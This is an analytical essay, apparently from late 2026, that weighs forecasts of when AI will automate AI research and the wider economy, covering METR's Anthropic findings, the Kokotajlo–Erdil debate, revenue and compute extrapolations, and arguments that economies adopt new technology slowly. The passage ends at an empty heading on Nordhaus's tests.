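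The published numbers are less decisive than the headline. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's confidence rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider can reasonably believe that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but has little way to check whether AI caused most of the speedup.

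Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in its early November filing to sell shares that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks the company already has.

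Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. AI progress comes partly from algorithms and partly from larger training runs. To double overall progress through algorithms alone, AI has to make algorithms improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers and experimental chips matter equally, the researchers' own output has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold by now.

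In informal reports, Anthropic's staff say that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's calculation, but such self-reports are weak evidence. Anthropic's own count of code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and its *When AI builds itself* says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Cotra's calculation can also support the sceptics. If ten times as much research labour produces only twice the progress, shortages of chips and easy ideas are already offsetting most of the gain.

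In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In real research at OpenAI, agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, while on METR's tasks they succeed as often on tasks of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success, where the time horizons predicted from models' Epoch scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier ones.

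A constant gap would cause only a short delay, because going from three hours to forty hours takes fewer than four doublings, or a little over a year at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is too short to show whether the slower growth will continue, but if it does, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI will be able to run a research project.

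### Kokotajlo's revised dates

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved further on this evidence than most. He and his co-authors now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027, when it could replace the best human researchers. They estimate that AI gives a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is close to what METR's figures imply, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. That speed-up is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

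Lifland and colleagues reached the new date by several routes.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch index helps researchers | July or December 2027 |
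| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within a year of one another, but their agreement offers limited reassurance because the methods rely heavily on the same data from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the contribution of AI, most of the dates move later together. The earliest date is also sensitive to which model runs are included. It moved later when the team kept only runs that also matched a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because an AI contribution that grew more gradually has further to grow.

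The team was not sure why its model had made such a large speed-up look so unlikely. It kept the model and selected the runs that fit the new evidence. This is sensible if the model is broadly right. But if the surprise came from a flaw in the model's structure, the selected runs may predict the next year no better than the rejected ones.

The straight-line extrapolations are in some ways the stronger argument because they don't assume that the loop gets stronger. They assume only that the past year's pace will last one more year and that progress in research taste means what the team thinks it means. The second assumption is harder to check.

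### Three objections

The most common objection is that experiments need chips, and AI can write code far faster than a company can buy hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. More efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments, and a researcher with better judgment would need fewer experiments. But small experiments may not be enough, because some of the gains may appear only in runs that use a great many chips. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 times at small scale.

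METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the objection. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and a year is a short time. Companies are also still adding chips quickly, so the finding is weak evidence that the loop could keep going on a fixed stock of chips for long enough to produce decades of progress.

Another objection is that AI progress comes from data, which people have to supply, rather than from clever algorithms. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that data is important and describes a study he paid for, in which Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. But Patel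 argues that the data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, and that an AI that can do AI research could do that too.

This is a good answer for pre-training. It is less convincing for work that leaves little written record, such as managing a factory or negotiating a contract, because filtering can't recover data that nobody collected. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that are useful in the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones, so AI could become superhuman at AI research without causing anything like an industrial revolution for some time.

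Patel expects the gains to spread to other fields. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images and general text. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these models now help in many other fields. Patel admits that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he claims that automated research would produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would be much more capable in every area.

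The remaining objection is that research involves more than tasks with checkable answers. Cindy Wu argued to Patel that someone has to define a metric before an AI can improve on it, and that turning vague goals into measures an AI can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Others could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

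The evidence from November supports Wu on the state of AI today. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is close to the skill Wu had in mind, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

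These results show a weakness as of late 2026, which may not last, given how quickly AI improved at mathematics. But Patel's argument from mathematics applies to skills that researchers can train against a clear signal of success. It gives no particular reason to expect equally fast progress where that signal is missing. If people still have to choose the goals and judge the results, they will limit the overall pace, and speeding up the other steps will help less and less.

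### The exchange between Erdil and Kokotajlo

In late November, Kokotajlo and Erdil, who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed how likely the software feedback loop is to produce AI better than any human expert within about three years (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo put the probability above 50%, and Erdil put it at 10 to 20%.

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and he expected AI's current weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

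Erdil did not dispute that AI is speeding up research, but he doubted that a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real data could sustain the feedback loop through many tenfold improvements. Without such a loop, he expects AI's spread through the economy to depend much more on growth in computing power. His median for full automation is 2040, earlier than the 2045 he gave in 2025 for remote work alone.

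The difference between 15% and just over 50% is smaller than the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's median dates suggests. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on a lot, including that even a 15% chance is high enough to need a plan. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

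## The case that automating all work takes decades of growth in computing power

Erdil expects AI to transform the economy, despite his later dates. He and Tamay Besiroglu, a former colleague at Epoch AI, founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In April 2025 they told Patel that they expected explosive economic growth. They disagree with forecasters who give earlier dates about how AI will produce that growth, and therefore about when it will happen.

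Kokotajlo expects AI to take over AI research first and the rest of the economy afterwards, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs. The extra output would pay for more chips, power stations and factories, which would allow more AI to run, and growth would accelerate. But this acceleration can begin only once AI has automated much of the economy, so it gives no reason to expect that automation to come early.

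Erdil made the argument most fully in an April 2025 essay defending multi-decade timelines. He saw only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, AI's algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in the stock of chips. Having mostly ruled out this software feedback loop, he had to forecast how quickly AI would spread through the economy if it kept improving at roughly its existing pace.

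### Revenue as a measure of automation

People who think AGI is close often point to how far AI has come in five years. Erdil asks which trend they are extending. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI could do, and extending the change in labour's share of the US economy would put full automation a century or more away. He prefers to extend the trend in revenue, particularly Nvidia's. Nvidia is the main maker of AI chips and publishes its sales every quarter, and its customers include AI companies, large technology firms and most other buyers of data-centre chips.

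To use this trend, he had to decide how much revenue would correspond to AI doing all remote work. He used the amount that people now earn for it:

- US workers receive about 60% of national output, or roughly $16 trillion a year.
- Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, according to the economists Dingel and Neiman, which makes about $7.4 trillion.
- The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion.
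- Most other countries have fewer jobs of this kind, so Erdil lowered the total to $20 trillion.

In early 2025 Nvidia's sales were running at about $157 billion a year. Seven doublings would take them to $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, AI would do all remote work by 2032.

Erdil thinks growth that fast is unlikely to last. Since ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's annualized sales had risen linearly, by about $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace they would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. He considers this much too pessimistic and assumes a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years (1 ÷ 0.7), the third 2.0, and the seventh 8.5.

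| Doubling | Annual revenue reached | Time for this doubling | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3 trillion | 1.0 years | 1.0 years |
| 2 | $0.6 trillion | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | $1.3 trillion | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | $2.5 trillion | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 5 | $5 trillion | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| 6 | $10 trillion | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| 7 | $20 trillion | 8.5 | 26.0 |

The last two doublings, from $5 trillion to $20 trillion, take up more than half of the 26 years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how fast AI revenue grows at a size no industry of this kind has reached, and the first few years of data are weak evidence about that.

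Erdil's precedent for a slowdown is the dot-com boom. By his figures, the combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then became about ten times slower. Revenue today is under $10 trillion, and Erdil counts at most two doublings since 2000 after inflation, compared with ten in the 1990s.

Those numbers are rough. Going from $800 billion to $10 trillion takes more than three and a half doublings, or nearly three after inflation, so "at most two" is right only if today's total is well under $10 trillion. Both totals also depend on what counts as an internet company. But even three doublings in 25 years is a large slowdown. Matthew Barnett, then also an Epoch researcher, gives much earlier dates than Erdil, but told him that the pattern is standard for startups, because small companies can grow quickly much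 more easily than large ones.

This is only one precedent, though, and Erdil himself thinks AI will eventually escape the limits that ended the dot-com boom, because AI can do the work needed to expand its own supply. He is betting that revenue growth will slow before this effect becomes strong.

### What has happened to revenue since

Nvidia reported sales of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, a rate of $463 billion a year. If sales had doubled every year since early 2025, the rate would have been about $530 billion. Erdil's slowing curve gives about $450 billion, and the straight line gives just under $300 billion.

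So far the slowing curve looks like the best forecast of the three, but growth has not been slowing. Nvidia's sales grew at an annual pace of about 64% in the first nine months, then by 103% over the next year. They rose 20% in the latest quarter, a pace that would more than double them in a year. The total matches the curve because sales at first grew more slowly than a doubling a year and have since reached that pace.

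Erdil's method gives quite different results if it starts from these newer sales. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year in each case.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Year revenue reaches $20 trillion, starting from January 2025 | Starting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | 2032 |
| 10% | 2034 | 2033 |
| 20% | 2040 | 2036 |
| 30% | 2051 | 2040 |
| 40% | 2077 | 2050 |
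| 50% | 2152 | 2071 |

With a 30% fall per doubling, less than two years of strong growth brings the date forward by about a decade, to 2040. Erdil's median is now also 2040, though he may have reached it by different reasoning.

Whether the wait lasts decades depends on the size of the slowdown. Even from the 2025 starting point, a 10% fall per doubling gives a wait of less than ten years, and a 20% fall gives 15. Erdil was therefore wrong to write that any slowdown would make the wait multi-decade, and that its exact size matters for the date but not for his broader conclusion. The case for decades needs growth to slow by close to the 30% he chose, and one precedent is not enough to show whether it will.

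The choice of company matters as much. Nvidia's sales reflect what AI companies and their suppliers spend, often years before customers pay for the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year. If Anthropic gets fewer customers than it expects, chip sales could fall sharply.

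Demand has grown quickly so far. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*) and more than 12 times as much as a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*). If its revenue kept growing 45% a quarter, Anthropic alone would be taking in $20 trillion a year by the middle of 2030.

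That won't happen, since Anthropic would then be collecting nearly a fifth of today's world output. Anthropic itself warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Still, anyone extrapolating AI revenue in late 2026 can arrive at 2030 or 2050 using defensible-looking data, so this method narrows the date much less than Erdil's essay suggests.

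Erdil has also underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. In their podcast conversation, he and Barnett discussed Erdil's 2023 forecast that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years' time. By the spring of 2025 he expected this in 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic was most of the way to the higher figure in October 2026. Erdil told Barnett that he had learned more from his mistake about revenue than from AI's progress in mathematics, because revenue is a more objective measure and has more to do with the economy. By that standard, revenue growth over the past 18 months should have changed his views considerably.

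A more basic problem is that the $20 trillion threshold assumes AI will cost about as much as the people it replaces. If AI did all the same work for a tenth of the wages, and demand for the work stayed the same, its revenue would be only $2 trillion, just over two doublings from Nvidia's current sales. Revenue could also lag behind capability, because AI might be able to do all remote work years before customers pay it to. Erdil answers the cost objection by arguing that AI workers will not be cheap, at least at first.

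### The cost of running AI workers

Once AI can do a task, it usually seems to do it far faster and more cheaply than a person. Erdil argues that this advantage shrinks as tasks become more demanding. He estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. Agents and reasoning models generate long stretches of intermediate text before each answer or action, and all of it uses computing power.

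Erdil cited the AI industry's revenue per chip as evidence for this. In early 2025 the world had a few million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and the industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about $10,000 per chip, roughly the same as world output per person. The figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release, even though the models had become much more capable. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI had automated the economy, and would not have been surprised if it fell.

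Anthropic's recent growth suggests that he was too pessimistic here. If its revenue grew twelvefold over the year while its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold, the rate Cunningham and colleagues give for the leading companies, then its revenue per chip nearly quadrupled. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may have added chips faster than its rivals, or moved some from training models to serving customers.

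Since AI also needs more data than people to learn something, Erdil expects it to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. He therefore compares future data centres with all the human brains in the world:

- If the price of computing keeps falling at its current rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years.
- Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ a second.
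- A human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, by his estimate, so eight billion brains do about 10²⁵.

Data centres would have ten times the computing power of humanity, and Erdil treats this as a natural point for AI's work to become more economically important than people's. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equal to four million brains on the same estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain.

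The date depends on the estimate of one brain's computing power, which is uncertain because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity a computer would have to reproduce. If computing power grows steadily from the 2024 level to 10²⁶ operations a second in 2045, it rises tenfold about every four and a half years and matches all human brains in about 2040. With the same growth, the match comes in about 2031 if a brain is equivalent to only 10¹³ operations a second, and in about 2049 if it is equivalent to 10¹⁷.

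Erdil also compares AI with the wrong group of people. His principle is that AI needs as much computing power as the people who do remote work now, but he counts everyone alive, including children, farmers and builders. If half a billion people could do their jobs remotely, their brains would total 5 × 10²³ operations a second, which data centres would reach in about 2034 on the same path. The date would move back again if AI uses computing power much less efficiently than a brain does, but then the comparison gives no date until someone measures the difference in efficiency.

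There is some evidence that AI uses computing power less efficiently than brains do. Besiroglu told Patel that a brain uses perhaps 10²⁴ operations to learn what it knows, or 10¹⁵ a second for about 30 years. The largest AI training runs had already passed that total by April 2025, yet the resulting models could not do most people's jobs. This supports the view that brain-scale computing power is not enough by itself, and it weakens the case for using brains to predict when AI will be able to do those jobs.

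Erdil accepts that AI workers will have advantages over people. A company can train a model once and run any number of copies, and it can use those copies to replace its most productive staff first. He answers that both advantages already existed in 2025, and AI revenue per chip was still no higher than the value of a typical person's output.

### The abilities that are still missing

Erdil bases his doubts about progress on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find hard, such as chess or advanced mathematics, have often been easy for computers, while tasks that almost anyone can do, such as picking up a cup, have been hard.

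The usual explanation is that evolution has had much longer to improve some human skills than others. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing, moving and pursuing goals in a changing environment. Besiroglu estimates that advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old, and chess is far more recent. Evolution has had little time to make people good at either, so human performance at them is easier for a machine to beat.

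Erdil and Barnett discussed a way to tell which abilities evolution has refined. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much computing power, including the effect of better software, to go from ordinary club player to world champion level. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so such a wide gap suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. If nearly everyone performs a task at a similar level, evolution probably did optimise people for it, and the task should be harder for AI. Barnett's example is assembling flat-pack furniture, which most people can do but few do brilliantly.

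This matters for forecasts because employers pay mostly for common skills, not the rare ones that impress people. An AI that can prove a theorem may not be able to do an office job, even though a person who could prove it probably could. Erdil thinks the office job depends more on noticing when a plan has gone wrong and adapting it. In early 2025, one of Anthropic's Claude models was playing the game *Pokémon Red* and got stuck for days in a cave called Mount Moon, even though it could probably have told a player how to get out.

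Besiroglu turned this into a rough forecast for Patel. Over about ten years, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained roughly three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, including mathematics and code. That is about one ability for each thousandfold increase, or one every three years. AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and combine sight, sound and text as people do.

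At one ability every three years, all three would arrive by about 2034. The later date comes from limits on computing power. Three more abilities would need about nine more tenfold increases in computing power, and Besiroglu thought only three or four remained before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. That would be enough for one more major ability, perhaps slightly more, before growth in computing power slowed to the pace of the economy.

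A count of three past abilities is a weak basis for a forecast. Counting mathematics and programming separately would give a faster rate, and treating independence and long tasks as one ability would leave fewer to wait for. Patel objected at the time that companies had added reasoning to existing language models with very little extra computing power, and might add independence with just as little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight, because researchers trying to build it in 2015 would first have needed far more chips, trillions of words of training data and many other advances. He thought independence might need a similar series of inventions.

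AI has since made much progress on one item on the list, as its success on METR's week-long software tasks shows. If the leading companies' computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, it had grown only about sevenfold since Besiroglu spoke, far short of a thousandfold. That suggests he overestimated how much computing power an important new ability requires.

Erdil had already objected to this kind of evidence in 2025, arguing that METR's tasks are tidy, while real projects involve vague instructions and huge bodies of existing code. OpenAI's much weaker internal results are consistent with that objection. AI can now work for longer on well-defined software tasks, but it is much less clear that it can do so elsewhere.

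The recent results in mathematics are harder to interpret. Erdil told Patel that he had never seen a reasoning model invent a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, apparently without inventing such a concept, and Moravec's paradox implies fast progress in mathematics anyway. If Erdil and Besiroglu can set aside every success at an impressive task in this way, they need to name some achievements that would count against their view.

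### Their own tests

When Patel asked what would change their minds, Besiroglu suggested having AI play an unfamiliar video game from start to finish. The game could be any on the online store Steam released after the model's training, so that no tutorials or discussions could help. Besiroglu said success would be a substantial reason to expect AGI sooner. So would OpenAI earning something like $500 billion a year, though $100 billion would not.

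Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is anywhere near $500 billion. AI may pass the test with games much sooner. In April 2025 Erdil thought AI was still very far from being able to pick up a typical Steam game and play it. By November 2026 he told Patel that he expected AI to do this in 2027.

Patel also brought up booking a flight, which AI agents could not do properly in April 2025. Erdil expected them to manage it by the end of that year but did not think it would mean much, because booking flights is only a small part of a travel agent's job. Patel argued that the rest of computer work consists of similar steps. Erdil compared this to saying that everything people do consists of moving parts of their bodies, where each movement is simple but putting them together is difficult.

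If Erdil is right about 2027, AI will pass the test with games 13 years before his median date for full automation. He may already have allowed for this when he chose 2040. But his forecast for 2027 also includes the laundry-folding robots, and handling soft objects is an old, highly evolved skill of the kind that should come late according to Moravec's paradox. If progress is rapid in both areas, the paradox would explain much less of the remaining delay.

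### Erdil's changing dates

Erdil has been giving dates for long enough to show a pattern, though not always for the same event.

| Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of jobs that were fully remote at the time | 40 years, or about 2063 |
| Spring 2025, with Barnett | AI can do any job that a person could do remotely | 30 years, or about 2055 |
| Spring 2025, with Barnett | Growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row | 2055 to 2060 |
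| April 2025, essay and interview | Full automation of remote work | 20 years, or about 2045 |
| November 2026 | "Full automation" | 2040 |

He gave the figures of 30 and 20 years at about the same time for nearly the same event, so a ten-year difference between any two of his answers may mean little. But his expected wait fell from 40 years in 2023 to about 13 in 2026, which is too large a change to dismiss in that way. If "full automation" includes physical work, the change is even larger, because the later forecast is for a harder event.

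Besiroglu was slightly more optimistic in 2025. He told Patel to take about five years, or 20%, off Erdil's forecasts. That put his own forecast for automating all remote work at around 2040.

Barnett accepts much of Erdil's reasoning. He agrees that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work, and that a data centre full of brilliant scientists would matter less, partly because research in fields such as biology is a small share of economic spending. He had also seen OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, get stuck because it couldn't work out which button led to the next page. Yet he estimated that growth would exceed 5% in 10 to 15 years, about a third of the time Erdil expected. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* says they mainly disagree about how much harder it is to give AI the ability to act independently than to give it specialised intelligence.

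Barnett also objected to how Erdil forecasts. He asked whether Erdil had moved his dates significantly later at any point in the previous three years. If new evidence always moved them earlier, he argued, Erdil could predict the direction of the next change and should "update all the way" now instead of moving a little each time.

Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to show a bias. Before he studied AI, he might have guessed 200 years until growth of 30% a year, and Barnett would have said the late 21st century, so perhaps both were responding to the same evidence from different starting points. His reply was reasonable in early 2025. Since then he has moved his forecast to 2045 and then to 2040, and AI companies' revenue has again beaten his expectations, so Barnett's objection is stronger now. It doesn't show how far Erdil should move his forecast, and five years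 would be a modest correction for someone who considers revenue the best evidence.

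## The case that economies absorb new technology slowly

Erdil's dates are late mainly because he thinks AI is still far from being able to do most jobs. Others would expect a long wait even if AI gained those abilities tomorrow. They think that most of a technology's economic value comes only after firms, workers and regulators have changed how they operate, and that these changes take decades.

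Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "normal" in a sense that includes electricity and the internet, and Narayanan compared AI's scale to that of the Industrial Revolution in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). By Karnofsky's definition, the two are forecasting transformative AI, but they expect it to come gradually.

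### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their stages from research on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations eventually rearrange themselves to get the full benefit. The examples in the table follow Narayanan's World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

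| Stage | Example in AI | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Product | A code editor with AI built in | Unreliable models, costly mistakes, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their habits and learn the risks |
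| Reorganisation | Highly personalised products | Company structures, job roles, laws and social norms |

Most of the argument concerns the last three stages. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let them try harder roads and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because a car can't safely learn by crashing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra described two such delays. A company can't learn from its product's failures until they happen in the real world, and customers may not want to be the ones it is tested on.

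Adoption is even slower where mistakes can seriously hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. There are good reasons for caution. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis during testing.

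Medicine also provides evidence against a lag of decades. According to an undated City Journal article, the US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 1,200 AI applications, up from about 40 a decade earlier. Most help doctors read scans. Hospitals may not use many of them, but the thirtyfold increase suggests that even a strict regulator can approve products quickly.

### What Narayanan conceded about AI that improves itself

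The 2025 essay claimed that its argument would apply "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". A year later Narayanan was more guarded, telling the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a possible example.

Narayanan still isn't very worried about it. He thinks people treat four achievements as one: AI that improves itself, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None guarantees any of the others. A company that announced self-improvement might mean only that its model had proposed many small changes and kept the ones that raised a score, which researchers automated long ago. Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers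 around the world. Narayanan expects the near-term gains to come in qualities a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. Four months later, METR estimated that AI had caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress, which suggests that the company is already past the more modest of those two kinds of self-improvement.

Narayanan also thinks today's models could transform the economy without further improvement, perhaps over a couple of decades, as firms make them reliable, connect them to existing systems and supply them with professionals' unwritten knowledge. Regulators would have to change some rules too. Taken literally, this puts the transformation in the 2040s, which is earlier than his reputation suggests and before the expert panel's unconditional median of about 2057 for AGI. To justify a date in the 2050s or later, a forecaster who expects slow adoption therefore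 also has to think that today's AI is less capable than Narayanan believes, or that adoption will take longer than he expects.

The weakest step in his argument is from the claim that these barriers lie outside the laboratory to the conclusion that better AI won't remove them faster. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such bottlenecks structural and argues that they don't disappear when companies develop models faster. That is true of some barriers. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. But it is much less obviously true of connecting a model to a company's old software, because that is largely a programming job and AI is already good at programming.

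### The tasks that AI can't do

Economists have a more general reason to expect slow growth. If production needs many kinds of work, the work that AI can't do limits total output, however cheap everything else becomes.

Suppose an economy needs every task in fixed proportions, like the ingredients in a recipe, and AI takes over 80% of the work at no cost. The people who did that work move to the other 20%, which then has five times as many workers. Output can rise fivefold, but no further until AI can do more of the work. If AI instead made people ten times faster at the 80%, output would rise 3.6-fold.

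| Share of work that AI can't do | Highest possible output, compared with today | Time to reach it at 30% growth a year | Yearly growth if it takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.6 years | 2.8% |
| 20% | 5 times | 6.1 years | 6.6% |
| 10% | 10 times | 8.8 years | 9.6% |
| 1% | 100 times | 17.6 years | 20.2% |

The example is too pessimistic because people can buy more of whatever has become cheap and less of everything else. It is also too optimistic about how quickly workers can change occupations, since a laid-off accountant would have to retrain before working as a nurse.

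Even so, the bottleneck is a weaker objection than it first appears. Even if AI could not do a fifth of all work, the economy could grow at 30% a year for six years. The bottleneck limits how much output can grow, but doesn't determine how quickly. To argue that growth will be slow, sceptics must also show that adoption will be slow, and a fivefold gain over 25 years would still mean growth about three times as fast as today's.

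The argument is much stronger for the present, when AI can do only part of most jobs. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering and maintaining it. Writing and debugging was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI makes that third ten times faster and changes nothing else, an engineer gets 1.4 times as much done. Even if AI made it instant, the figure would rise only to 1.5.

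### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated AI's effect on the whole economy by adding up its effects on individual tasks. The formula in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) is short:

productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). AI would produce that much growth for ten years if, for example, it cut costs by 14% in tasks worth 5% of GDP.

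The formula can also produce large gains. If AI halved the cost of tasks worth 40% of GDP, productivity would rise by 20%, or about 1.8% a year for a decade. Other economists' estimates vary widely too. Karger and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who started from estimates of what GPT-4 could do with extra software around it and got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, up to about 19 times Acemoglu's figure. These results depend heavily on what the economist assumes AI can do, and assumptions from the GPT-4 era are out of date.

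*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's estimate mostly leaves out AI's effect on research, and suggests that even a modest shift towards research that uses more computing could double productivity growth. This is a serious omission for any forecast beyond a few years. New inventions create products and tasks that weren't in the economy when Acemoglu measured the shares, so his method can't capture most of their value.

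### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

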